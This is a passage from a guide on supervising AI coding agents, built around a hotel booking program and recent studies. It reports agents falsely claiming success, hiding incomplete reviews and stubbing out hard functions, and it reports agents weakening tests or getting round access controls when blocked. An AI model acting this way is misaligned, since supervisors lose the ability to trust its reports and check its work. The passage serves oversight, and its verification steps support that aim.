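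Other studies do not settle the question. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) counted 41,374 cases of broad exception handling in code from AI assistants, but a count doesn't show whether people do better. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) compared agents' and people's pull requests (proposed changes to a project) from 2024 and 2025. He found known security weaknesses in 2.9% of the agents' pull requests and 4.6% of the people's. Kraishan did not search for swallowed exceptions, so this doesn't contradict Parris. But he also found large differences between agents, so a general statement about agents can easily be wrong about the one in use. Projects reversed 6.1% of Codex's merged changes within 90 days, compared with 11.5% of people's and 14.5% of those by Devin, another agent.

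It is worth searching an agent's code for swallowed errors, whether or not people swallow fewer, because tests tend to miss error-handling code. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that error handling was the most consistently under-tested part of agents' changes, with miss rates of up to 86.0% in Java and 81.0% in Python. The program's log may not record these errors either. *Do AI Coding Agents Log Like Humans?* (Ouatiti, Sayagh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents changed logging less often than people in 58.4% of repositories. When written instructions called for logging, agents failed to comply 67% of the time.

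### Why reports go wrong

One explanation for false claims of success is training. If a grader can't check the work behind a confident report, a false claim of success may score as well as a true one, and better than an admission of failure. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI blamed false claims by its model o3 on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. Yang and colleagues cite a model trained to simulate software environments that learned to add assurances of success to its output, which raised its scores but not its accuracy.

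So training can produce false claims, but nobody has measured how many of them it explains. OpenAI says it reduced o3's false claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The later GPT-5.6 models still did badly in Smyth's trial, but the models and tasks were different, so the result doesn't show whether the remedy works. A proper test, which Parris proposes as future work, would compare versions of one model trained with and without the rewards suspected of causing false claims.

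Smyth and colleagues also suggest a subtler version in which the grader is not at fault. If the training tasks were easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, training never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it. The two would differ only on longer or more tedious tasks.

Missing context explains other failures. An agent that has tested a plugin only with a mock has no evidence of how the real program will respond. Delegation creates a similar problem, because the main agent may see only a subagent's summary. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, the models opened more of the files, but in 83 to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, they still hid or denied that the review was incomplete. Missing context can't be the whole explanation, though, because in the main trial all the files fitted into each model's context window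 and the evidence against a false claim was in the agent's own session.

An agent may leave a bug out of its report because it didn't notice it. This explanation has the best experimental support, from Patel's comparison of described and undescribed defects. It also fits the eleven cases in Dhuri's trial of a rules file in which Codex over-claimed after its own tests had passed. It may explain some of the false claims about files too, since an agent can write "I reviewed every file" without checking the list of files it opened. None of these studies shows that an agent knew its report was false. In Tang's study, nearly half of the cause labels for misreporting marked the cause as undetermined.

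### Checking a report

Suppose the booking rules have passed and the supervisor reopens `rules/` so the agent can speed up the search for clashes. The agent moves the comparison into a database query and writes "before or on" in both places. It reports: "The search is faster and handles all booking cases. All relevant tests pass. Two changeover tests were already failing."

1. Ask for the exact command and its unedited output. Here the last line is "6 passed, 2 deselected", so "relevant" meant six of the eight tests. Asking only whether the agent ran the tests is of little use. In the 288 steps where Dhuri could check, the agent had always run them before its final message.

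2. Run the full command on a clean copy of the submitted commit. The result is six passes and two failures. For claims about a running program, check which version is running and whether the test used the real components.

3. Test the claim that a failure is old. The tag `rules-accepted` marks the last approved version, and Git can open it in a separate folder:

```
git worktree add ../before rules-accepted
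cd ../before
python -m pytest tests/rules
```

All eight failing tests pass on the code without the agent's change, so the change caused the failures. Both runs need the same installed packages and database version, or the difference may come from those. Wang and colleagues found that agents seldom made this comparison before calling a failure old or unrelated.

4. Back in the clean copy, search the added lines for caught errors and defaults:

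```
git diff rules-accepted HEAD |
  grep -nE '^\+.*(except|suppress|return None|return \[\]|or \[\])'
```

The pattern will miss some cases and flag harmless ones. A reviewer can check each match by finding the line of the contract that lets the program carry on, then writing a test that causes the error. For the faulty service, the test only needs mock storage that fails to save, and it will get "Booked" instead of an error. One match is a reason to search the rest of the project. In the assistant system that Wu describes, a bug repaired in one place reappeared in eight others two days later because the lesson was recorded only in the first repair.

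5. Ask what the agent did not do: which lines of the contract it didn't test, which files it didn't open, and which errors it saw and left. The answers can save time, but a clean answer proves little. Smyth and colleagues asked every agent to explain how it had chosen the scope of its review, and most of the incomplete reports were still misleading.

A second model can help check long reports if it has the session record. Yang and colleagues built a checker on GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim with the record. It found 87.0% of the unfaithful claims, and 90.9% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The same model found only 59.7% when it was given the record and a general request to find unfaithful claims. Neither version can find a bug that left no trace in the session, so the independent test run is still necessary.

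The five steps take a few minutes for a layer as small as the booking rules. In the cases Yang and colleagues traced, once the user had challenged a false claim, dealing with it took a median of three more user turns and nearly six minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the user's time between messages. The supervisor of the booking program now has two failing tests, a command that reproduces the failures, and an earlier commit on which both tests pass.

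## Getting failing code repaired

An agent told only to make the two failing changeover tests pass may hide the symptom without fixing the cause. This is less likely if the agent must find the cause before changing any code.

### The repair procedure

1. Stop new work on the program.
2. Reproduce the failure on a clean copy of the submitted commit, and keep the command and its output.
3. Before any edit, have the agent state the cause, the layer where it lies, and a result that would disprove the explanation. The agent then runs that check.
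4. Keep the failing test locked. If no test exposes the fault yet, write one from the contract and confirm that it fails.
5. Have the agent make the smallest change that removes the cause, in the layer where the cause lies.
6. From a clean checkout, run the failing test, the rest of that layer's tests and all the tests of the layers below. If the layers above exist, run their tests too.

The third step matters because different faults can look the same to a user. Suppose the service and the page are finished by now, room 1 is booked from the 3rd to the 5th, and a guest in New York reports that the page refuses her the 5th to the 7th. The comparison in the booking rules may be wrong. But the page may also be converting her dates to local time and asking for the 4th to the 6th, which the rules should refuse. Two quick checks tell these apart:

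| Check | Comparison is wrong | Page sends wrong dates |
|---|---|---|
| Call `can_book` directly for the 5th to the 7th | no | yes |
| Print the dates the service receives | 5th and 7th | 4th and 6th |

The agent states that the rules layer treats the departure day as occupied, and that a "yes" from the direct call would disprove this. The call returns "no". Storage might still be returning a wrong departure date, so the agent also prints the stored booking. The booking is correct, which means the fault is in the rules layer.

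### Two repairs of the booking bug

The agent had moved the comparison into a database query. The correct repair deletes two equals signs (names with a colon belong to the requested stay):

```
- AND :arrival <= departure AND arrival <= :departure
+ AND :arrival <  departure AND arrival <  :departure
```

The agent could instead leave the query alone and add a special case to the web page:

```
answer = service.request_stay(room, arrival, departure)
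if answer == "Room taken":
    # Allow same-day changeovers.
    answer = service.request_stay(room, arrival + one_day, departure)
```

When the guest now asks for the 5th to the 7th, the first request fails and the second saves a stay from the 6th to the 7th. One-night stays end in an error, as they did when the service added a day to the arrival date, and the page still refuses the 1st to the 3rd. The two locked tests still fail because they call `can_book` directly. The complaint seems settled only because the guest sees "Booked", and a test that looked only for that word on the page would have passed.

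Like the earlier workarounds, the special case allows clashing stays once somebody corrects the query. When the rules reject a stay from the 4th to the 6th, the page tries the 5th to the 6th and shows the guest "Booked". A full repair therefore has to remove the special case and correct the comparison.

### Patches that keep the faulty code

Agents often patch around old code instead of removing it. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' repairs on SWE-bench Verified with patches from five leading 2025 submissions, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. In 494 of 1,703 passing patches (29.0%), the model kept logic that the developers had removed and added a condition or bypass around it. A language model sorted the patches into types; in the most common, the new condition handles the reported case and the old code still runs for every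 other input.

On the 197 tasks that all five submissions solved, the models edited the correct file for more than 92% of the lines the developers had deleted, but removed the exact line in only 45 to 52% of cases.

The original tests seldom check that old code has been removed. Ebrahimi and colleagues took 34 tasks in which much of the developers' repair was deleting code, and added a check that fails if that code is still there. Four newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, made 136 attempts. The success rate was 63.2% with the original tests and 41.9% with the added check.

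The check searches the source for the old lines without running the program, and a patch that keeps them may still behave correctly, so the drop of 21 points does not mean that a third of the passing repairs were wrong. The researchers also chose the tasks because they needed a lot of deletion. A test of behaviour is fairer for the booking program. Once the query is correct, a request through the page for the 4th to the 6th must be refused, and nothing must be saved.

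In a separate set of 200 tasks that required only deleting code, Opus 4.8 succeeded on 79% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 74%. Explicitly telling the five tested models to delete the code rather than work around it changed their success rates by at most 2.5 points in either direction. Telling them exactly which lines to delete raised the rates by 6.5 to 31.5 points, although Sol still failed 19.5% of the tasks, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. Once the agent has confirmed the cause, the supervisor should name the lines to delete, then check the diff for any other deletions.

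### What must change and what must stay the same

Kiro's *The bug fix paradox*, an undated post from the tool's makers, proposes writing down both halves of a repair before the agent edits anything. A "bug condition" describes the inputs that trigger the fault, and a second statement gives the correct result for them. For all other inputs, the program must behave as it did before. Applied to the booking bug, this gives:

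- **Bug condition:** no booking clashes with the requested stay under the contract, but at least one booking of the room ends on its arrival date or starts on its departure date.
- **Must change:** `can_book` returns "yes" for these requests.
- **Must stay the same:** every other request gets the same answer as before.

In Kiro's workflow, a person can correct these statements and the proposed cause before the tool writes tests or code. The tool then tests both halves on the unrepaired program, using hundreds of randomly generated inputs. The tests for the bug must fail for the predicted reason, and the tests for everything else must pass. If the tests for the bug pass or fail in some other way, the proposed cause is wrong. After the repair, the tool reruns the same tests unchanged. Testing random stays through the web page would soon expose the special case, which fails for one-night stays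 and for guests who leave on the day another arrives.

The method treats the old program's behaviour as correct everywhere outside the bug condition, so it can preserve a second fault. For example, if the rules layer still treated a storage failure as an empty list of bookings, a test could require `can_book` to return "yes" while storage was down. The supervisor should therefore check the tests' expected answers against the contract. According to Kiro, the method suits logic errors better than performance problems or race conditions, such as two guests booking at the same moment.

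The post presents two worked examples, a crash in a small data structure and a memory leak in the messaging system Apache RocketMQ. It gives no success rates, no comparison with ordinary prompting and no independent test, so readers should treat the method as a vendor's proposal. Most of the method is ordinary good practice that a supervisor can follow without the tool.

### When there is nothing to repair

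A bug report can prompt an agent to change code that already works. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues tested this in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML. Their benchmark, FixedBench, consists of 200 SWE-bench Verified tasks to which they had already applied the developers' fix. The agent received the original bug report and should have left the program's code alone, though changes to tests and documentation did not count against it. The five models tested made unwanted changes in 35 to 65% of cases.

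The wording of the prompt had a large effect. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which two of the models correctly left the code alone:

| Prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 65.0 | 60.5 |
| "Please edit the codebase" | 56.5 | 36.5 |
| Reproduce the issue, then fix it | 65.5 | 47.5 |
| Reproduce it, then fix it or report that it is absent | 80.5 | 88.5 |

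Asking the agents to reproduce the fault did not help unless the prompt also allowed them to leave the code unchanged. Sonnet's session records contained an acknowledgement that the bug was already fixed about equally often under the last two prompts (79.5% and 81.0%), but its subsequent actions differed. More reasoning had no significant effect on GPT-5.4 mini either.

The same permission made agents too passive when a fault was only partly fixed. On 150 tasks with an inadequate patch already in place, Sonnet wrongly left the code alone in 70.7% of cases with the plain report and 81.3% with the last prompt. For GPT-5.4 mini, the figures were 77.3% and 93.6%. This error could easily occur with the booking rules. If somebody has corrected only the first comparison, a booking from the 5th to the 7th works but one from the 1st to the 3rd does not, and an agent that tries only the dates in the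 complaint will find no fault. The agent should have to run every example in the acceptance table before it reports that the program is correct.

Users' complaints create a similar problem. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), ordinary agents made unnecessary edits after 56 to 80% of mistaken complaints about working code. But when rules told agents to stand firm, those using one model left the code unchanged after 54 to 70% of valid bug reports. An agent needs a way to check complaints by running the program, rather than a standing instruction to believe or doubt the user.

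### When the agent cannot make the repair

The supervisor has to accept either a repair or one of three other answers: there is no fault, the test is wrong, or the agent cannot fix the code. An agent that says the test is wrong must quote the part of the contract that the test conflicts with. *ImpossibleBench* showed that letting agents stop and report such a conflict can sharply reduce shortcuts.

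*Knowing When to Stop* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on the third answer, which put obstacles in the way of 102 solvable repair tasks. Some obstacles needed outside help, such as a source folder that the agent could not write to. The locked `rules/` folder is the same kind of obstacle for an agent working on the service. Eight models attempted the tasks with a limit of 80 steps. In 98.6% of the runs that needed help, the agent had enough evidence that it needed help, after about seven or eight steps on average. It then made another 39 tool calls on average, and 34.0% of these runs continued to the limit.

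The agents could already end a run by reporting unverified work. When the researchers added a tool for handing the problem to a person, with instructions for using it, the share of runs that reached the limit fell to 6.7%. Attempts to get round access controls or weaken the tests also fell, from 3.89% of runs to 0.68%. A small drawback was that in ten runs the agent gave up on a temporary fault that would have cleared after another try. The obstacles were all in the agent's environment, so the experiment doesn't show whether an agent can tell when a bug is too hard for it.

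Chen and colleagues had a language model judge the handover reports. Nearly all of them named the obstacle, but 35.7% did not fully describe what the agent had already done or checked. The repair prompt can ask for this and for the four permitted answers:

```
test_guest_may_arrive_on_a_departure_day fails. Reproduce it first.
State the cause and a result that would disprove it. Run that check.
Then choose one:
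  REPAIR       change only the faulty lines, in the layer at fault
  NO FAULT     show the output for every acceptance example
  WRONG TEST   quote the line of the contract that it contradicts
  CANNOT DO    name the obstacle, the causes ruled out, the edits made
               and the tests run
All four are acceptable results.
```

### What repeated attempts achieve

When a repair fails, the obvious response is to paste the new error into the conversation and ask again. Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, studied how quickly this stops working. They gave 18 models up to six attempts at short programming problems and fitted the effectiveness of each attempt to a curve:

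*E*(*t*) = *E*₀ *e*^(−*λt*)

Here *E*₀ is the success rate of the initial attempt, *t* is the number of debugging attempts after it, and *λ* is the rate of decline. For a mid-range model in the study, *λ* was about 0.76, so effectiveness falls by 80% after ln 5 / 0.76 ≈ 2.1 attempts, before the third attempt. Most of the models lost 60 to 80% within two or three attempts. Part of this decline is to be expected from any model, because the problems still unsolved by the third attempt are the harder ones.

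The researchers also tested a fresh start on nine of the models, clearing the conversation and giving the model only the original problem, while keeping the total at six attempts. Restarting at the 80% point improved all nine models' results by 0.4 to 9 percentage points. Restarting earlier helped seven and slightly hurt two. These models are small or old. The stronger Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem within two attempts, so there was no decline to measure.

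Later work also found that most of the gain comes early. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) gave seven models up to four rounds of repair on short problems, and the first two rounds accounted for 76 to 95% of the improvement. Errors that produced a wrong answer, as the booking bug does, were the hardest to repair. The models fixed about 45% of them, compared with about 77% of errors from undefined names.

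More repair rounds can be worthwhile when each one brings new information. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system for repairing software packages that fail to build, which reads the new build log after each attempt before trying again. With GPT-5-mini, it had repaired 28.8% of the packages after one round, 43.4% after two and 53.9% after three. Feng and colleagues found that a second attempt helped much less on larger coding tasks.

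### Whether a fresh session helps

In real repositories, restarting from scratch is usually a poor use of a limited budget. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, analysed 147,002 recorded runs by open-weight models. Attempts at the same task mostly had the same outcome, so a failed task was likely to fail again. After 20,000 tokens, none of the methods they tried could predict which attempts at a task would succeed. In 216 of 224 calculated comparisons under a fixed total budget, letting runs continue past that point solved more tasks at lower cost than abandoning them. These comparisons cover runs stopped partway, whereas a supervisor usually decides whether to restart after a finished repair has failed a test.

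The work a new session inherits seems to matter more than the restart itself. Srinivasan and colleagues cite a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which one model solved 66.6% of tasks normally, 66.8% with restarts from nothing and 71.8% with restarts that kept the abandoned run's edits. But *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) found that two very small models did 6 to 7 points worse when shown their own failed program than when they retried without it. A somewhat larger model showed no clear difference.

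A long session can also get stuck on a detail. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol session that had worked on a project for more than eight hours. In the next hour, 52 of its 55 comparisons with a reference program were about how code was coloured on the screen, and it passed no additional hidden tests. Two fresh sessions that started from the same code checked many more features and made progress within half an hour. On two other projects, a fresh session's early lead was only about half a point.

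A different model can diagnose the failure and leave the agent to write the repair. *PAUSE* (2026) gave agents repair plans written by GPT-5.6 Sol for 223 failed runs. The agents solved 79 of the tasks when they resumed from just before their first edit. When they started over with the same plans, they solved 81 but used 22% more tokens.

### When to retry, revert or hand over

These results suggest the following rule. No study has tested it as a whole, and the limits are a matter of judgement.

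| Situation | Next step |
|---|---|
| The repair failed but ruled out a cause or left fewer tests failing | Retry in the same session, normally no more than twice |
| Two repairs have failed, or the agent returns to a cause already ruled out | Revert to the last accepted commit and open a fresh session with the contract, the failing test and the causes ruled out |
| The repair breaks an accepted test or spreads into other layers | Revert at once |
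| The fresh session fails too | Have another model diagnose the fault, and try its plan once |
| That plan fails | A person takes over |
| The contract is unclear, the test may be wrong, or the repair needs access the agent lacks | A person takes over at once |

A third retry is reasonable if each failure brings a new error message, as with the package builds. The supervisor switches to another model after one fresh session because further attempts by the same model will probably also fail. If the last accepted commit already contains the fault, reverting to it only removes the failed repairs, and the new session still has to find the cause.

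The two tests that the booking program now fails both pass on `rules-accepted`, so the supervisor can restore that version immediately. Guests get a slower but correct search, and the agent can repair the faster one without hurry. If the agent corrects only one comparison at first, failures fall from two to one, so the supervisor allows another attempt.

If the page's special case had been in use, reverting the code in Git would not restore the database, and stays that guests requested from the 5th would still be recorded from the 6th. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, found that restoring a snapshot of the whole machine helped agents mainly when their progress was stored outside the repository, for example in databases. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots the study used. Restoring an old snapshot of the guest house's database would also erase every booking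 made since, so a person has to compare the affected records with what the guests asked for and correct them one by one.

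## Results from whole projects and firms

Most trials so far varied one practice at a time on tasks that took an agent minutes or hours. Large projects combine many practices over weeks, and the evidence about them comes from engineers' accounts of their own projects and from firms' records of what their developers produce.

### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun, a widely used program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript, was originally written in Zig. Programmers release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects much of the code that causes such faults. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Bun's creator supervised agents that translated 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments, into Rust in 11 days. Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. He now works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December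 2025.

About 50 automated workflows divided the job among up to 64 agents at a time. Sumner first spent about three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust, and had it record the results in a guide. He tried the process on 3 of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent wrote each change, two others looked for faults in it without seeing the first agent's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections.

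Bun's developers had written its test suite in TypeScript, and the tests run the finished program, so the same suite worked on the Rust version. On Linux, the suite contains 60,624 tests with nearly 1.4 million assertions. The agents first fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, then worked on the failing tests. The number of failing test files on the build servers fell from 972 to 23 within two days. Sumner merged the port after every test had passed on all six platforms and he had checked by hand that the tests were really running. He reports that the agents didn't skip or delete any tests.

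Several of the rules came from early mistakes. Two minutes into the full translation, agents began to undo each other's work with Git commands that affect a whole folder. Sumner banned these commands, along with slow ones such as running the compiler. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, agents replaced difficult functions with empty stubs and wrote long comments to excuse their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and both habits stopped within a few hours. Written rules were not enough for the stress tests, some of which start 10,000 processes. Sumner had the operating system limit each run's memory and processor time, but the machine still crashed several times.

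The port cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that it would have taken three engineers a year, and says the company would never have spent that much time on it.

### What came to light after the merge

By July, the team had found and fixed 19 regressions from the port, all of which had got past the tests and the reviewing agents. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the Zig code added a file to a list inside an assertion. The Rust version used a kind of assertion that the compiler removes, along with everything inside it, from the published program. The bug didn't appear in the development version, so the build that users receive needs testing too.

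Another regression came from a forgotten placeholder. An agent had set the size of a storage block to 64 and left a comment saying the value was temporary until a later phase. The original size was at least 2,048 in the affected part of the program, and the change cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded that limit. A placeholder that stopped the program with a "not built yet" error would have been much harder to overlook.

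The team has since completed 11 rounds of security review by an AI tool and set up continuous fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it fail. The first 100 billion runs of Bun's parsers led to about 15 proposed changes, which people review. An unofficial digest of the project's commits, *Bun’s Rust rewrite hardens runtime, HTTP, and installs* (2026), lists 36 security fixes in the week of the merge, though some or all of those faults may predate the port. *Rust on My Bun*, a commentary, mentions a bug report that the new code fails even basic checks by Miri, a tool that detects invalid operations in Rust programs. Sumner says Miri now checks a growing part of the code.

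Some outside evidence suggests that the port works. In July, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, found the names of 563 source files from the Rust version in the published Claude Code program, so a very large number of people were already running that version. Prisma, a company that runs a service on Bun, tested a memory leak it had encountered. The old version's memory use passed 900 MiB after about 96 rounds, while the Rust version's peaked at about 118 MiB over 4,096 rounds. Bun (2026) released the first stable Rust version on 20 August. An update two weeks later fixed 202 issues, but that total doesn't separate porting mistakes from older bugs and missing features.

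### A C compiler from parallel agents

The second project, from February 2026, started without any code. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, they produced about 100,000 lines of Rust at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux 6.9 kernel for three kinds of processor.

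Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, gave the agents very little direction. Each agent worked in its own container, chose what seemed the next most obvious problem, and claimed it by adding a file to a shared folder. He spent most of his effort on the tests and the agents' environment, because an agent with a faulty test "will solve the wrong problem". He collected existing compiler test suites, wrote scripts that built well-known open-source programs, and added tests when he saw the agents make new kinds of mistakes.

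This worked well while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, since each agent could take a different one. Linux was harder because it was a single pass-or-fail test. All 16 agents hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the Linux files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault was not in the selected files. If it failed, the script could move more files to GCC until only the faulty ones were left for the new compiler. Each agent could then work on a different fault.

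Near the end of the project, new features frequently broke existing ones, so Carlini added continuous integration and stricter rules to stop new commits from breaking working code. He also writes that fixes and new features frequently broke working parts when he tried to remove the compiler's last limitations. The new checks probably helped, but he gives no regression rates from before and after to show how much.

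The compiler passes 99% of most compiler test suites, including GCC's own, but it still has serious gaps:

- It cannot produce the small 16-bit program that starts Linux on x86 processors, and calls GCC for that part.
- Its assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a program that can run, still had bugs, so Carlini used GCC's for the demonstration.
- It fails to build some projects.
- Its output is less efficient than GCC's with all optimisations switched off.

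In a February note, Willison (2026) summarises Chris Lattner's review of the code. Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler framework, was generally impressed, but he argued that design and stewardship matter more when agents automate coding.

### Comparing the two projects

| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | a working program in Zig | a design outline |
| Model | Claude Fable 5 (pre-release) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
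| Agents at once | up to 64 | 16 |
| Time | 11 days to merge | 2 weeks |
| Size | about 1 million lines added | about 100,000 lines |
| Cost | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Standard of correctness | Bun's test suite and the Zig code | compiler test suites and GCC |
| Known faults | 19 regressions, since fixed | missing 16-bit output, buggy assembler and linker, slow output |

Sumner's safeguards may not be why the Bun port became a product that people use and the compiler did not. He had a newer model and eight times the budget, and translating a program is a different task from designing one.

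Both projects had a large test suite before the agents wrote any code, and a reference program that gave the right answer in most cases the tests missed. Most new projects have neither. The guest house project has no existing suite of 60,000 tests and no earlier program to compare its first version with, so the agents' code has to be checked against the contract and the acceptance table instead.

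Once a layer has passed, it can serve as a reference for later changes. When the agent moves the clash search into a database query, the supervisor can run the accepted version and the new one on the same requests and compare the answers. There are 465 possible stays with both dates in March, which gives 465 × 465 = 216,225 pairs of one stored booking and one request for the same room. If the new query uses "before or on" instead of "before", the two versions disagree on 8,990 of these pairs, or 4.2%. Testing 100 pairs chosen at random would expose the bug with a probability of about 98.6%. But mistakes in the reference can carry over to the new version. Bun's agents translated an old off-by-one error, which became visible only when the smaller block size let real projects reach it.

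Neither project finished one layer before starting the next. Sumner had the whole program translated before any of it ran, because he expected a gradual port to fill up with temporary code. His stages applied to the whole program, which had to compile, then start, then pass the tests. Carlini's agents chose their own order. The accounts therefore support strong tests and automatic gates, but they provide little evidence about building in layers.

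Like OpenAI's description of its layered project, both accounts come from employees of the company that sells the model. Nobody reran either project without the reviewing agents, the ban on certain commands or the gate. People also seldom publish long accounts of failed projects. These two accounts show what one experienced engineer can achieve with good tests, but not how often such a project succeeds.

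### More changes than people can review

Firms' records cover ordinary work as well as showcase projects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technical director set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

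The company reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. AI tools probably didn't cause all of this increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, and removed changes that affected everybody in the same month, output was 1.46 times as high after adoption. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, though these averages probably understate an effect that grows with use.

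Review changed much more than the headline number suggests:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests grew to 3.1 times the baseline and reviewers to 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. If the percentages and the total use the same baseline months, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the extra load was approvals without comment.

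This did not produce an obvious drop in quality. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues call the merge rate essentially flat, although it drifted from 91% to 85%. But the merge rate is weak evidence of quality when the people and programs that approve changes have become more lenient, since METR found that many patches that pass their tests would not satisfy a careful maintainer. Developers revert a change only after somebody notices a fault, which can take months. He and colleagues conclude only that there was no sudden drop, and say their measures could miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain.

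Results from public projects are less uniform. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people wrote with AI help closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories for AI research and development. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI use, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, so a few prolific people may account for most of it.

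### From code to releases

Faster coding should eventually lead to more finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the gain gets that far, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. These are the estimated effects of using all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to agents that work unattended:

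| Measure | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately, but total use of new apps did not.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input is a poor replacement for the other. If both inputs have equal weight, the output of a stage is

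*Y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3),

where *x* is the output of the previous stage and *h* is human effort, both equal to 1 at the start. If agents double *x* and people work no more than before, *Y* rises by 21%. However large *x* becomes, *Y* never rises by more than 26%. The equal weights are only for illustration, but the model has such a ceiling whenever human effort has any weight at all.

He and colleagues show directly that review, one of the human stages, came under strain. The release figures don't separate review from planning, testing and deciding what to publish, which also take people's time. Releases may also have grown in content, but a release with three new features counts the same as a release with one. The study covers mainly public repositories and has only indirect measures of quality.

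The supervisor of the booking program has the same problem on a small scale. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the supervisor has two hours a day for it, only six changes can be reviewed each day. If the agent writes thirty, the other 24 have to wait or go in unread. He et al. advise firms to set targets for review coverage and depth as well as output, and to decide in advance which changes may skip human review. For the guest house, a new colour on the web page could go in after automatic checks alone, while changes to the contracts, the accepted tests or `rules/` would always need human review.

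These studies don't show which safeguard a supervisor should adopt first. Demirer and colleagues compared developers with and without AI tools, but did not compare ways of supervising those tools. Everyone at the company that He and colleagues studied had the same review policy, budget and training, so measuring the effect of any of these would require comparing companies.
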